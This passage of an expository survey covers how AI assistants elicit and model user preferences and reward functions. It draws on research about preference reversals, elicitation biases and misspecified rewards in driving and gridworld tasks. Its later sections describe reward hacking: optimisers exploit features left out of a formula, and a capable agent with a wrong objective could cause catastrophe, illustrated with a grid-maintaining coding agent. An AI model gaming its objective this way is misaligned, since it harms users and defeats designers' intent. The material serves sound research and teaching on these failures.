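The interviewer also had no information about which posts were available, so its questions invited preferences that no post could satisfy. One participant asked for Star Wars content in both descriptions, but the feed based on the interview contained posts that seemed unrelated to Star Wars. Popowski and colleagues explain that when there are few posts on the main topic, the additional preferences can outweigh it. They had tried to prevent this by having participants rate how important each answer was. They suggest that a better system would tell users when it can't find enough good posts, so they could revise a preference before it spoils the result.

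### Clear wishes that no reward function fits

A user may have complete and stable preferences that a reward function can't express. The usual kind is a Markov reward function, in which the reward for a step depends on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on anything earlier. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that some tasks have no such function, whether tasks are defined as sets of acceptable policies, rankings of policies or rankings of trajectories.

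A version of their main example needs only two states. The day-tripper travels once in the morning and once in the afternoon, each time by bike or by bus. Either is fine, but they want to use the same one both times, because otherwise they would have to leave a hired bike behind or find one halfway through the day. The acceptable policies are bike–bike and bus–bus. The value of a policy is

V = r(morning, first choice) + γ · r(afternoon, second choice)

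Suppose some reward function makes both acceptable policies optimal. Since bike–bike is optimal, switching to the bus in the afternoon can't improve it, so the bike must be at least as good as the bus in the afternoon. Since bus–bus is also optimal, the reverse must hold too. The two therefore have equal rewards in the afternoon and, by the same reasoning, in the morning. But then bike–bus and bus–bike are also optimal, although the user wanted to exclude them.

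Relaxing the requirement doesn't help. Perhaps the acceptable policies needn't be equally good, as long as each is better than both of the others. But the same four rewards appear on both sides of this equation:

V(bike–bike) + V(bus–bus) = V(bike–bus) + V(bus–bike)

If both policies on the left were better than both on the right, the left side would be larger, which is impossible. Abel and colleagues use the opposite case, in which the user wants a different action in each state. Swapping the names of the actions in one state turns one case into the other. They also mention a grid in which the task is to keep moving in the same direction, whichever it is.

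An assistant that asks this user to compare finished trips would misunderstand the answers. The user prefers bike–bike to bike–bus, which implies that the bike has the higher reward in the afternoon, but also prefers bus–bus to bus–bike, which implies the opposite. If the assistant treats the answers as strict inequalities, no reward function fits them. If it uses the softmax, the best fit gives bike and bus equal rewards and predicts that the user will answer both questions at random, so the assistant would conclude that the user has no preference even though the user is perfectly consistent.

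Such tasks also turn up in random samples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether a reward function could make exactly those policies optimal. In nearly all the settings they tried, no such function existed for some of the sets. The share of sets without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

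They also give an efficient algorithm, based on linear programming, that finds a suitable reward function or determines that none exists. This would be a useful check before an assistant acts, but the algorithm requires the acceptable policies as input, and an assistant that asks first is usually trying to find those out. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single function that works in both. A user who could write a correct reward function for each of two cities might therefore have none that is right for both. This further limits Ng and Russell's claim that reward functions transfer well.

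### Adding history to the state

The standard reply is that the states are too coarse. If "afternoon" becomes two states, "afternoon after cycling" and "afternoon after taking the bus", the assistant can give a reward of 1 for repeating the morning's choice and 0 for switching. Both acceptable policies then score higher than the others under a Markov reward function.

The drawback is that the assistant has more rewards to elicit. The small example goes from four rewards to six, but the number can grow exponentially. Abel and colleagues give this as one reason for not studying rewards that depend on the full history. Suppose the trip has ten legs, with a choice of bike or bus for each, and the assistant uses four bound queries per reward, as in the earlier calculation.

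| What the state records | Rewards | Bound queries |
|---|---|---|
| Current leg only | 20 | 80 |
| Current leg and first choice | 38 | 152 |
| Current leg and all earlier choices | 2,046 | 8,184 |

The assistant only has to remember the first choice here, because it can subtract a point for every leg that differs from that choice. With a feature that counts such legs, the user would only have to supply one weight. But to ask for so little, the assistant has to know which part of the history matters, and it can't learn that from questions about the original states. It might find out if the user mentions the hired bike in reply to an open question, or objects to a plan that mixes the two.

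*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2023) gives the exact conditions under which a Markov reward function can represent a user's preferences. The preferences must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a further axiom about time, which roughly requires that a step the user has already taken doesn't change how they compare the possible continuations. The day-tripper violates this axiom, since having cycled in the morning changes how they compare bike and bus for the afternoon. Adding history to the state solves that problem, but it doesn't help a user who violates completeness, the axiom that a person can compare any two options. The shopper who has never heard of lyocell can't yet compare it with the alternatives, and needs an explanation before the assistant can elicit a preference.

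## Do the answers measure what the user wants?

A user who can compare every option, and whose preferences fit a reward function, may still give answers that misstate it. Some errors are random slips, while others push every answer in the same direction. If an assistant averages n independent answers to the same question, its expected squared error is

error² = bias² + variance / n

Suppose the day-tripper's true k is 0.05 and the answers scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.04. The typical error falls from 0.04 after one answer to 0.01 after sixteen. If the answers scatter around 0.12 instead, the error falls only from 0.081 to 0.071, and more answers cannot bring it below 0.07.

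### Choosing and pricing

Preference reversals could in principle be noise, and the psychologists who first reported them checked this. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 students twelve pairs of imaginary bets, such as:

- a safe bet with a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1
- a long shot with a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2

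In one pair, the safe bet is worth $3.95 on average and the long shot $3.94. The students picked one bet from each pair, and about an hour later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. The paper gives detailed results for six pairs with no bets in common, and the other six gave almost identical results. The students picked the safe bet about half the time, but 127 of them (73 percent) set a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had picked the safe bet. The opposite reversal, picking the long shot but setting a higher price on the safe bet, was rare, and 83 percent of the students never made it.

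Across the six pairs, students picked the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot 42.5 percent of the time, and did the reverse 3.1 percent of the time. Random slips would not be so lopsided. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether students could have produced these figures by sometimes misreporting a single true ranking, with one error rate for choices and another for prices. If p is the probability that a student truly prefers the safe bet, p(1 − p) would have to be 0.295 to fit the data, but it can't exceed 0.25. Indifference doesn't explain the result either, because students who reversed rated their preferences just as strong as other students did.

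The effect persisted in a third experiment, even though the 14 students played for real winnings on a roulette wheel, answered everything three times, and were reminded of their earlier answers before the last round. Six reversed every time they could and five did so sometimes. Lichtenstein and Slovic also released part of an interview with one student who picked the safe bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. Someone could sell this student the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet, which the student prefers, and buy that back for 400. The student would lose 150 points without playing either bet. When the experimenters confronted 11 of the students with their inconsistencies, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after hearing about a trick like this one. The other two insisted that their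 original answers were how they really felt.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downward, usually too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. The kind of price also mattered. Sellers asked for an average of $3.56 more than the long shots were worth, while people in another experiment, who named the most they would pay, offered about 4 cents less than their bets were worth. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, also attribute reversals to the overpricing of long shots. They explain the overpricing by scale compatibility, meaning that payoffs weigh more heavily when the answer is itself an amount of money.

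Grether and Plott had hoped to discredit preference reversals. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they instead saw more reversals when they paid people according to their answers, although later researchers have questioned the measure behind that observation. They describe a serious threat to economics, because the data suggested that people might not be maximizing anything at all. Collins and James (2015) note that Cox and Grether reduced the effect in 1996.

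Both kinds of answer look reliable to an assistant. If scale compatibility also applies to day trips, a user who answers in euros will give price too much weight, so "What would you pay for trip C?" will produce a higher k than "C or B?" Repeating either question would make the assistant more confident without revealing the conflict. It would have to ask both questions to find the conflict, and it still wouldn't know which answer to trust.

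### Gambles and certain outcomes

The standard gamble avoids prices, but it works only if the user takes probabilities at face value. People tend to treat probabilities above about one third as lower than they are and smaller ones as higher (probability weighting). They also overvalue a guaranteed outcome compared with a risky one (the certainty effect).

Both habits also distort the certainty-equivalent method, in which the assistant fixes the lottery and the user names a certain outcome that would be equally good. Suppose every euro is worth the same to a user who treats a 50 percent chance as though it were 42 percent. This user will say that a certain 42 euros is as good as a 50 percent chance of 100 euros. The assistant takes the 50 percent literally and gives 42 euros a utility of 0.5, when it should be 0.42. It wrongly concludes that the first euros matter more to this user than later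 ones.

Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities are Distorted or Unknown*, propose a trade-off method in which the probabilities cancel out. In their main experiment, participants imagined having one of two diseases without knowing which. The common operation would give them 5 more years of life with disease 1 and 6 with disease 2. A new operation would give them 2 years with disease 1 and Y years with disease 2. The method has three steps:

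1. Ask which value of Y would make the two operations equally good. Call the answer x₁.
2. Replace the 6 years in the common operation with x₁ and ask again. Call the new answer x₂.
3. Continue in the same way until the answers cover the range of interest.

Let w be the weight that the user gives to disease 2, whether or not it matches the real probability. The first answer means that

w·u(x₁) + (1 − w)·u(2) = w·u(6) + (1 − w)·u(5)

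and therefore

w·[u(x₁) − u(6)] = (1 − w)·[u(5) − u(2)]

The right-hand side is the same in every round, so each answer is the same amount of utility above the last. The assistant doesn't need the value of w, as long as w stays constant. To keep it constant, the 2 and 5 years should be below all the other outcomes, because the weight people give to a possibility can depend on whether it is the better or the worse one.

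Wakker and Deneffe analysed the answers of 41 students and medical residents, 20 of whom also answered standard gambles. If people maximized expected utility, the two columns of years in this table would match, and the last column would match the first.

| Utility by the trade-off method | Years, trade-off method | Years, certainty equivalents | Probability given in the standard gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
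| 0.25 | 11.3 | 10.1 | 0.535 |
| 0.50 | 17.0 | 15.2 | 0.698 |
| 0.75 | 23.1 | 21.4 | 0.875 |

The certainty equivalents are slightly too low and the standard-gamble answers are far too high. Probability weighting can't explain the standard-gamble answer of 0.535. People overweight small probabilities, so a user for whom 11.3 years has a utility of 0.25 should have accepted a chance below 25 percent. Wakker and Deneffe suggest that people who answer in probabilities also pay more attention to the risk, which is another example of scale compatibility. In a similar experiment with money, the standard-gamble answers were again too high, but the results of the other two methods didn't differ significantly.

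These differences are large enough to change a decision. Suppose a patient with these average answers can choose either 11.3 years for certain or a gamble with a 40 percent chance of 31.5 years and a 60 percent chance of 6 years. The gamble has a utility of 0.40. An assistant using the standard gamble method would choose the certain option, which it would value at 0.535, but one using the trade-off method would value that option at 0.25 and choose the gamble.

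The second assistant isn't obviously right. This patient would refuse the gamble if asked directly. Wakker and Deneffe designed their method to help people choose by expected utility, so they regard the refusal as a distortion to correct. But a patient who values certainty for its own sake may disagree, and the algebra can't settle that disagreement. The trade-off questions also always came first in the experiment, so their order may account for some of the differences.

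The method also has practical drawbacks. It takes more questions than the standard gamble, and each one compares two gambles. Because every answer becomes part of the next question, an early mistake affects all the later questions. Wakker and Deneffe had to drop nine of the original 54 participants for contradictory or missing answers, and another four because no lifespan was long enough to balance the two gambles in the last question.

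### Weights that ignore the range

Users only partly take account of how much the options differ, although swing weighting was supposed to make them do so. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) found that people adjusted their weights too little when the range of an attribute changed. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reports von Nitzsch and Weber's results on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment. The results ranged from 0.17 to 0.75 and averaged 0.34.

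In the day-trip example, prices ran from 10 to 60 euros, and the user correctly gave the price swing 83 points, against 100 for interest. If all the trips cost between 28 and 32 euros, the right number is about 7. Suppose the user makes only a third of that reduction and says 58. The assistant then calculates k as 0.58 × 3/4, or about 0.43, which is almost nine times too high. It has to choose between a trip with an interest score of 8 for 32 euros and one with a score of 6.5 for 28 euros. At a k of 0.43, saving 4 euros is worth 1.7 points, which is more than the 1.5-point difference in interest, so the assistant books the cheaper trip. The saving is worth only 0.2 points to the user, so they end up 1.3 points worse off.

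Monat gives a similar example with three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The most expensive car has the best mileage, performance and style, but the buyer gives price 70 percent of the weight. If the analyst rescales each attribute to run from 0 to 10 without changing the weights, the cheapest car wins 7.0 to 3.0. With an index of 0.62, it still wins, 5.07 to 4.94.

Monat's solution is to let users set the ends of the scale from their own experience, by naming an excellent price and a terrible one. The $200 difference then stays small on the scale. Monat tested this on 42 people, using similar cars. The best car came first for all 42 with the new scales and for 41 with swing weighting, so the choice of car hardly changed. The methods differed more on the other two cars. Under swing weighting, six people's answers favoured the cheapest car over one that cost $100 more, performed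 equally well and had better mileage and style. With the new scales, nobody's did. But the terrible prices people named ranged from $22,000 to $60,000, and the method assumes that each person's importance weights fit the range they had in mind.

Asking about trade-offs may be a better solution. According to Monat, Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) found an index of only 0.12 when people stated importance directly, 0.62 for swing weighting, and 0.63 to 0.78 when they judged how much of one attribute to give up for another. Fischer attributes this to people noticing the range when the task makes them compare attributes. The answer to a question like "Would you pay 4 euros more for 1.5 points?" doesn't depend on noticing the range, because the question states both amounts.

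### The same question on another day

Reversals and range errors come from how the assistant asks, but people also change their answers when the question stays the same. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. Each participant had up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients per session. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the layout changed to make them harder to recognise.

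In the larger of two studies, 52 people answered enough questions to be counted. They departed from their usual answer less than 1 percent of the time for three easy pairs of patients and 12 to 14 percent of the time for three controversial pairs. Only five people gave the same answer every time for all six pairs. Consistency on the controversial pairs varied widely, from people who always chose the same patient to people who split their answers evenly.

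Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's weights for features such as years of life gained, and found that answers changed most when the two patients had similar total scores. A softmax choice model predicts the same pattern. Haste doesn't seem to cause the changes, since for one controversial pair, people spent an average of 13.7 seconds on their unusual answers and 9.1 seconds on their usual ones.

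The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions across all possible pairs of patients. Models of the same person's sessions agreed on 80 percent of pairs on average, compared with 73 percent for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement between one person's sessions arises because a model fitted to 60 answers is imprecise. Even when a simulated participant followed fixed rules, models of its sessions agreed on only 89 percent of pairs. The remaining gap of nine points suggests that people weighed the patients somewhat differently from one session to the next.

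Repetition can reduce much of this error. If someone gives their usual answer 80 percent of the time, a single survey records the wrong answer 20 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority of three answers is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the majority of five is wrong 6 percent of the time. The questions probably have to be asked on separate days for the errors to be independent, because a passing mood could affect every answer in one sitting. Repetition doesn't reduce the error for someone who is split evenly, but it does show that they are split, which a single survey can't.

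Boerstler and colleagues consider a single survey adequate when the answers are clear or when 80 to 90 percent stability is good enough. They advise against basing policy on one when the stakes are high and the questions difficult. Difficult questions are also hard to avoid, because once an assistant roughly knows the weights, only close calls can refine them. This hardly matters for a day trip, since the user loses little by taking the slightly worse of two similar trips. But the choice of who gets a kidney matters to the patients, even though the person answering may be indifferent. The study's participants were online volunteers with nothing at stake, and doctors or patients might be more or less consistent.

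### When the user reports value instead of reward

Sequential tasks introduce another error, in which users confuse reward with value. Regan and Boutilier leave this problem unsolved. Their bound queries are about the immediate reward, and their simulated users never confused the two, so their tests can't show how much harm the confusion does.

In the museum itinerary, the rewards were −3 for removing the museum and 2.5 for each garden. Suppose the user instead gives the long-run value of each step: 2 for removing the museum, 5 for adding the first garden and 2.5 for adding the second. The assistant records these as rewards and adds them up to 9.5, although the three steps are worth 2 in total. It counts the second garden three times, since that garden's 2.5 points are in all three answers. If the user could instead keep the museum and add a guided tour worth 3 points, the tour would be the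 better choice, but the assistant would remove the museum.

More questions won't help, because the user will keep giving the same consistent answers. If the assistant knew what the answers measured, it could use them correctly by choosing the step with the highest number, here the tour, at 3 against 2, instead of adding the numbers up. But those numbers are correct only for the situation the user had in mind. If one of the gardens closes, the value of removing the museum drops from 2 to −0.5, while the reward for removing it is still −3.

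### When the assistant assumes the wrong choice model

Comparisons can go wrong in a related way. Most systems that learn from short clips of behaviour assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward, known as its partial return. Knox and colleagues proposed a different model in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (2022), in which people prefer the clip with less regret. For a task without chance or discounting, a clip's regret is

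regret = V*(first state) − [rewards in the clip + V*(last state)]

Here V* is the value of a state if everything goes as well as possible from there on. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Knox and colleagues found that the regret model fitted a set of real human preferences better and led to reward functions closer to what people wanted.

Suppose the day-tripper is five minutes' walk from a viewpoint worth 10 points and loses 1 point for each minute of walking. One clip shows two minutes of walking towards the viewpoint, and another shows two minutes of walking away.

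| Clip | Total reward | Value of the last state | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the viewpoint | −2 | 7 | 0 |
| Away from the viewpoint | −2 | 3 | 4 |

The partial-return model predicts that the user will pick each clip half the time. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that the user will pick the first clip 98 percent of the time, which seems much more realistic.

If the user answers by regret, an assistant that assumes partial return has to find rewards that explain why the user keeps preferring the first clip. It might, for example, assign 0 points to a minute of walking towards the viewpoint and −2 to a minute of walking away. These rewards reproduce the user's answers perfectly, so further comparisons of this kind will never expose the mistake. They also give the right route, because they differ from the true rewards only by potential shaping. But if the viewpoint closes, the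 user would rather not walk at all, while the assistant still assigns 0 points to the walk and has no record that the viewpoint was the reason for it.

Switching to the regret model isn't always safe. *SP3O* (2026), which presents a method for learning from clips, points out that this model assumes the person understands how the whole environment works. A visitor who doesn't know where the viewpoint is can't tell which clip leads there and may pick the prettier path. The assistant would then mistake a taste in scenery for a judgement about the route. *SP3O* uses a model between the two that assumes only that the person understands what happens under the policy they are judging.

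Showing complete trips avoids much of the problem. The value of the last state is then zero, so if two trips start in the same place, the one with the higher total reward also has the lower regret, and both models predict the same choice. The two models can also lead to the same method. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* notes that the main way of fine-tuning language models on human preferences can be derived from either one. Partial return remains popular because it simplifies learning. The paper explores whether people can be influenced to answer as the chosen model predicts.

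## What goes wrong when a written reward function is optimised?

An assistant does not need a choice model to interpret comparisons or gambles if someone writes the reward function as a formula, with its features and their weights. But writing this formula is harder than answering any of the questions discussed so far, because the writer has to think of every feature that matters, put a number on each, and foresee what a planner will do with the total. In most of the research, the writer is an engineer designing a reward for a robot or a simulated agent, so the mistakes come from people who know how these systems work.

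Some wishes cannot be expressed as a Markov reward function, and even when a correct formula exists, it is hard to check because the optimiser also searches situations that the writer didn't think to test.

### How a small omission grows

Suppose the day-tripper writes "interest minus 0.05 times price" and forgets to mention queues. Each hour of queuing lowers a trip's value to them by 2 points. They check the formula on trips A, B and C. All three involve half an hour of queuing, which lowers each trip's value by one point, so the formula ranks them correctly. The assistant then searches the whole catalogue and finds trip D, with an interest score of 9, a price of 20 euros and four hours of queuing. The formula gives D 8 points and C 5.5. With queues included, D is worth 0 and C is worth 4.5.

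The omission did no harm among the three trips the user had in mind, but it became harmful when the assistant had more options, because searching for the highest score also selects options that raise the score by worsening something the formula leaves out.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a general version of this. Suppose the written function rises with each feature it mentions but omits some that the user cares about. If optimisation settles at a final state, the omitted features end up at their lowest possible values. This happens because the features compete for limited resources, so the optimiser can always increase the reward a little more by taking resources from an omitted feature.

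For example, suppose a twelve-hour day consists of s hours of sightseeing and 12 − s hours of rest, and is worth √s + √(12 − s) to the user, but the user writes down only √s.

| Hours of sightseeing | Written reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.73 | 4.73 |
| 6 | 2.45 | **4.90** |
| 9 | 3.00 | 4.73 |
| 12 | **3.46** | 3.46 |

Up to six hours, optimising the written reward also makes the day better. A user who saw only these early improvements would conclude that the formula was right. Beyond six hours, the written reward keeps rising while the day gets worse, and the assistant ends up planning a day with no breaks.

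Leaving something out is only one way to get a formula wrong. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts nine faulty rewards, in four simulated environments, into three types:

- **Misweighting:** the formula has the right features but the wrong weights, such as a k of 0.02 when it should be 0.05.
- **Incorrect ontology:** the formula uses a different measure for the same concept, such as the number of online reviews for how interesting a sight is.
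- **Incorrect scope:** the formula measures only part of what matters, such as admission charges without train fares.

The researchers trained agents on each faulty reward and scored them on the true one. In some cases, the agent's behaviour changed suddenly as its model grew larger. A formula that has worked well with a weak optimiser may therefore fail with a stronger one on the same task.

Researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking or specification gaming. The AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) attributes it to a misspecified task, not a flaw in the learning algorithm, which has optimised the formula as written.

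Most known cases are harmless, and designers can usually fix the formula. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when that would stop being true. They consider fixed objectives that score outcomes, in environments where nearly all possible outcomes are close to worthless to the designer. An agent that acts at random there achieves little but also does little damage. A very capable agent with the wrong objective can reach outcomes that nobody would reach by chance. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle even to get a change accepted, so the grid would keep running as before, and it would need considerable skill to cause a disaster.

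In an idealised setting, almost any fixed objective provably leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. The designer's message must contain at least as many bits as the mutual information between the true reward and the written one. A choice between two options yields at most one bit, so an objective that needed a million bits would take at least a million comparisons. In the same setting, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount provably avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. The argument matters more for an assistant with many ways to affect the world than for a day-trip planner with a fixed catalogue, which can cause few disasters.

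### Reward functions for self-driving cars

Specialists often get reward functions wrong, even in published work. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, in which a program learns to drive by trial and error from its rewards. They studied ten closely, usually writing to the authors for missing details. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function and the related settings.

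One check compares a drive in which the car goes halfway to its destination and crashes with one in which it stays parked. This comparison was possible for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash a higher total reward.

The other two put the drives in the right order but could still tolerate far too many crashes. To measure this, Knox and colleagues found the probability p of a safe arrival at which driving and staying parked have equal value:

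V(parked) = p · V(arrival) + (1 − p) · V(crash)

Suppose staying parked is worth 0, an arrival is worth 10 and a trip that ends in a crash is worth −90. A policy then breaks even with staying parked if it completes 90% of its trips, so one that crashes on one trip in eleven still beats staying parked. If a full trip is 10 kilometres and a crash happens halfway through on average, the break-even point is nine completed trips and half of a tenth for each crash, or 95 kilometres per crash. To require a million kilometres per crash, a designer would have to value a crashed trip at about −1,000,000. Few people would choose that number if asked how bad a crash is on a scale where arriving is worth 10.

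Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 crash. A car that crashed about 2,000 times as often would still have been acceptable under the strictest of the nine reward functions. One of the nine came from a racing video game, which the researchers say nobody should judge by real-world standards.

If the crash penalty is large, a beginner program that crashes constantly may score best by never moving. A designer might therefore defend a low penalty as a way to help the program learn. Knox and colleagues accept that a large penalty can have this effect, but suggest starting from a better policy or raising the penalty gradually to its true value, so that the final reward function still describes what people want.

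They also found reward shaping in 13 of the 19 publications. Shaping adds rewards for behaviour that the designer expects to help, such as staying near the centre of the lane. Unlike the potential shaping described earlier, these additions were not guaranteed to leave the optimal policies unchanged. One function penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. None of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping separated it from the true reward.

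All eight author groups that described how they arrived at their functions had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a program on it, watched the result and adjusted the weights or features until they were satisfied. Knox and colleagues think this may be why they saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the published work, since a designer would notice a car driving in circles to collect points. Trial and error can fix failures that occur during the trials, but it gives no assurance about other situations.

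### What thirty designers did with four numbers

Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92 percent had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. The researchers then watched 30 people design a reward function. The participants had experience of reinforcement learning from research or an in-depth course, and most were doctoral students.

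The task was a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal was to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it had a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. One correct reward function gave 1 whenever the agent wasn't hungry and 0 otherwise, and every available learning algorithm could learn from it.

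Even so, 97 percent of participants added shaping. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 percent of the final functions led to the right optimal policy, but only 47 percent did so in every layout. The usual cause of failure was the confusion between reward and value described in the previous section. Most participants (83 percent) ranked how good each situation was, and only 30 percent mentioned how rewards add up. One person gave 1 for neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and −1 for both. The optimal policy for these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking may sound reasonable.

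Suppose the food is nine steps away and the agent manages to eat for ten steps before it gets thirsty. It earns roughly 9 × 0.3 on the way there, 10 × 1 while eating and 9 × (−1) on the way back, a total of 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. It would earn more by drinking, which gives 0.3 per step with no risk.

Participants also fitted their functions too closely to one learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 people who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts. For 15 of them (68 percent), an earlier attempt did much better than the final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One person abandoned a function that later scored 138,092 and submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. The test is fairly easy to fail, because one better result with any of the three algorithms is enough. The researchers also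 used standard settings rather than the participants' own.

In a larger computer experiment with a similar result, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 versions of the four numbers and ranked the versions by how well the agents did. When they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean an identical ranking.

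An assistant that could always compute the exact optimal policy would avoid part of this problem, because the optimal policy for a given reward function and discount factor doesn't depend on the algorithm that finds it. Large tasks rarely allow exact solutions, so a designer who adjusts the reward function until the behaviour looks right is partly correcting for the optimiser's weaknesses. Those corrections can become errors when someone replaces the optimiser.

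### Treating the formula as evidence

The difference between 83 and 47 percent suggests that a written reward function is more reliable in the situations its writer considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) builds a method on this idea. The robot treats the written function as evidence about the true reward, and considers the environment the designer wrote it for.

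They assume that the designer tends to write a formula that leads to good behaviour in that training environment:

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β · w · φ̄(w̃, M))

w̃ stands for the written weights, w for the true weights and M for the training environment. φ̄(w̃, M) is the average total of each feature when the robot optimises w̃ in M, so w · φ̄ is the true reward of the resulting behaviour. The formula is a softmax like the day-tripper's, except that the designer chooses among reward functions instead of trips. β again measures how reliable the person is.

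The robot can then use Bayes' rule to infer the true weights from the written ones. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step, and the training map has a dirt path of six steps and a grass shortcut of four. Each square of grass carries either an extra 1-point penalty or no extra penalty, and the robot starts by assigning equal probability to both possibilities. The designer writes a reward that makes the robot take the dirt path.

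- If grass costs a point, the path is worth −6 and the shortcut −8. With β = 1, a designer choosing between a formula for each route would write this one with probability 0.88.
- If grass costs nothing, the shortcut is worth −4, and the probability is 0.12.

The robot is therefore 88 percent sure that the designer wants it to avoid grass. Now suppose the penalty for lava is either 10 points a square or zero. The training map had no lava, so every weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there. The robot therefore learns nothing from the formula's zero weight on lava, and still gives each penalty a 50 percent probability.

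In its new environment, the robot can take a four-step route across one square of lava or a ten-step detour. If it reads the formula literally, it scores the routes at −4 and −10 and drives into the lava. If it averages over its uncertainty, the lava route scores −9, which is still better than the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have it choose the route with the best worst case. The lava route could score as low as −14, so the robot takes the detour.

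"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on simulated maps called Lavaland. The robots trained on dirt and grass, then moved to maps that were 5 percent lava. Robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward function literally. They also did so in a harder version where the robot had no feature for lava and saw only 50 raw measurements per square. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into a known type of terrain. For the literal robots, the classifier was likely to mistake at least one square of lava for the target. The robots using inverse reward design had to infer the true reward from behaviour planned on the classified terrain, which made the inference harder.

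The same caution makes the robot avoid a pot of gold that wasn't on the training map, because the designer's formula is equally uninformative about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential. Their method also requires the true reward to be close to one of the weighted sums the robot considers. None of the reward functions in their tests were written by people.

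Booth and colleagues see their results as support for inverse reward design, since many participants' reward functions worked only in some layouts. But the results also raise a problem for its likelihood formula, which assumes that people choose weights for the behaviour they produce. Many participants instead chose weights by ranking situations. A robot that misunderstood how people chose the weights could draw overconfident conclusions from them, even in a familiar environment.

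### Showing designers where the formula fails

If a reward function is good evidence only about the environments its designer considered, the assistant can suggest which environment to consider next. He and Dragan (2021) propose a way to do this in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*. The designer writes a reward function for a few environments. The assistant uses the inverse-reward-design formula to estimate the true weights, then picks a new environment in which a revised function would be most informative. The designer revises the function, and the process repeats.

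The assistant ranks environments by information gain, as in the comparisons described earlier, but each query is an entire environment and each answer is an entire reward function. Writing that function is demanding, especially if it must also work in all the earlier environments. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), people write a separate function for each environment and the program combines them. He and Dragan support both versions and report that separate functions are less of a burden.

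They tested their method on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane, using a reward function with six weighted features. With simulated designers, the method recovered a good reward function faster than choosing environments at random or choosing the most crowded ones. Some of the most useful environments looked easy. In one, there were only two other cars on the road, but the current reward function made the car crash.

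They then recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution. The experts had ten minutes to learn the features and wrote functions over four rounds with each method. Nobody knew the experts' true rewards, so He and Dragan counted seven kinds of violation, such as collisions, leaving the road and stopping. The functions written with the new method caused the fewest violations on average in environments the experts hadn't seen. The experts also saw more bad behaviour in the environments the new method proposed than in the crowded ones.

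The violation count misses some bad driving, such as tailgating. Several of the proposed environments exposed near-collisions that broke none of the seven rules, which is a good reason not to search only for rule violations. However, the method can propose only environments that its simulator can generate, so if the designer and the simulator both leave out icy roads, the formula won't be tested on ice.

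### Checking a formula against preferences

Designers can also check a formula against someone's judgements of finished behaviour. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, score a reward function by how often it ranks pairs of trajectories in the same order as a person:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the reward function and the person agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only for the person. Without ties, agreement on 12 of 15 pairs gives a score of (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means complete disagreement.

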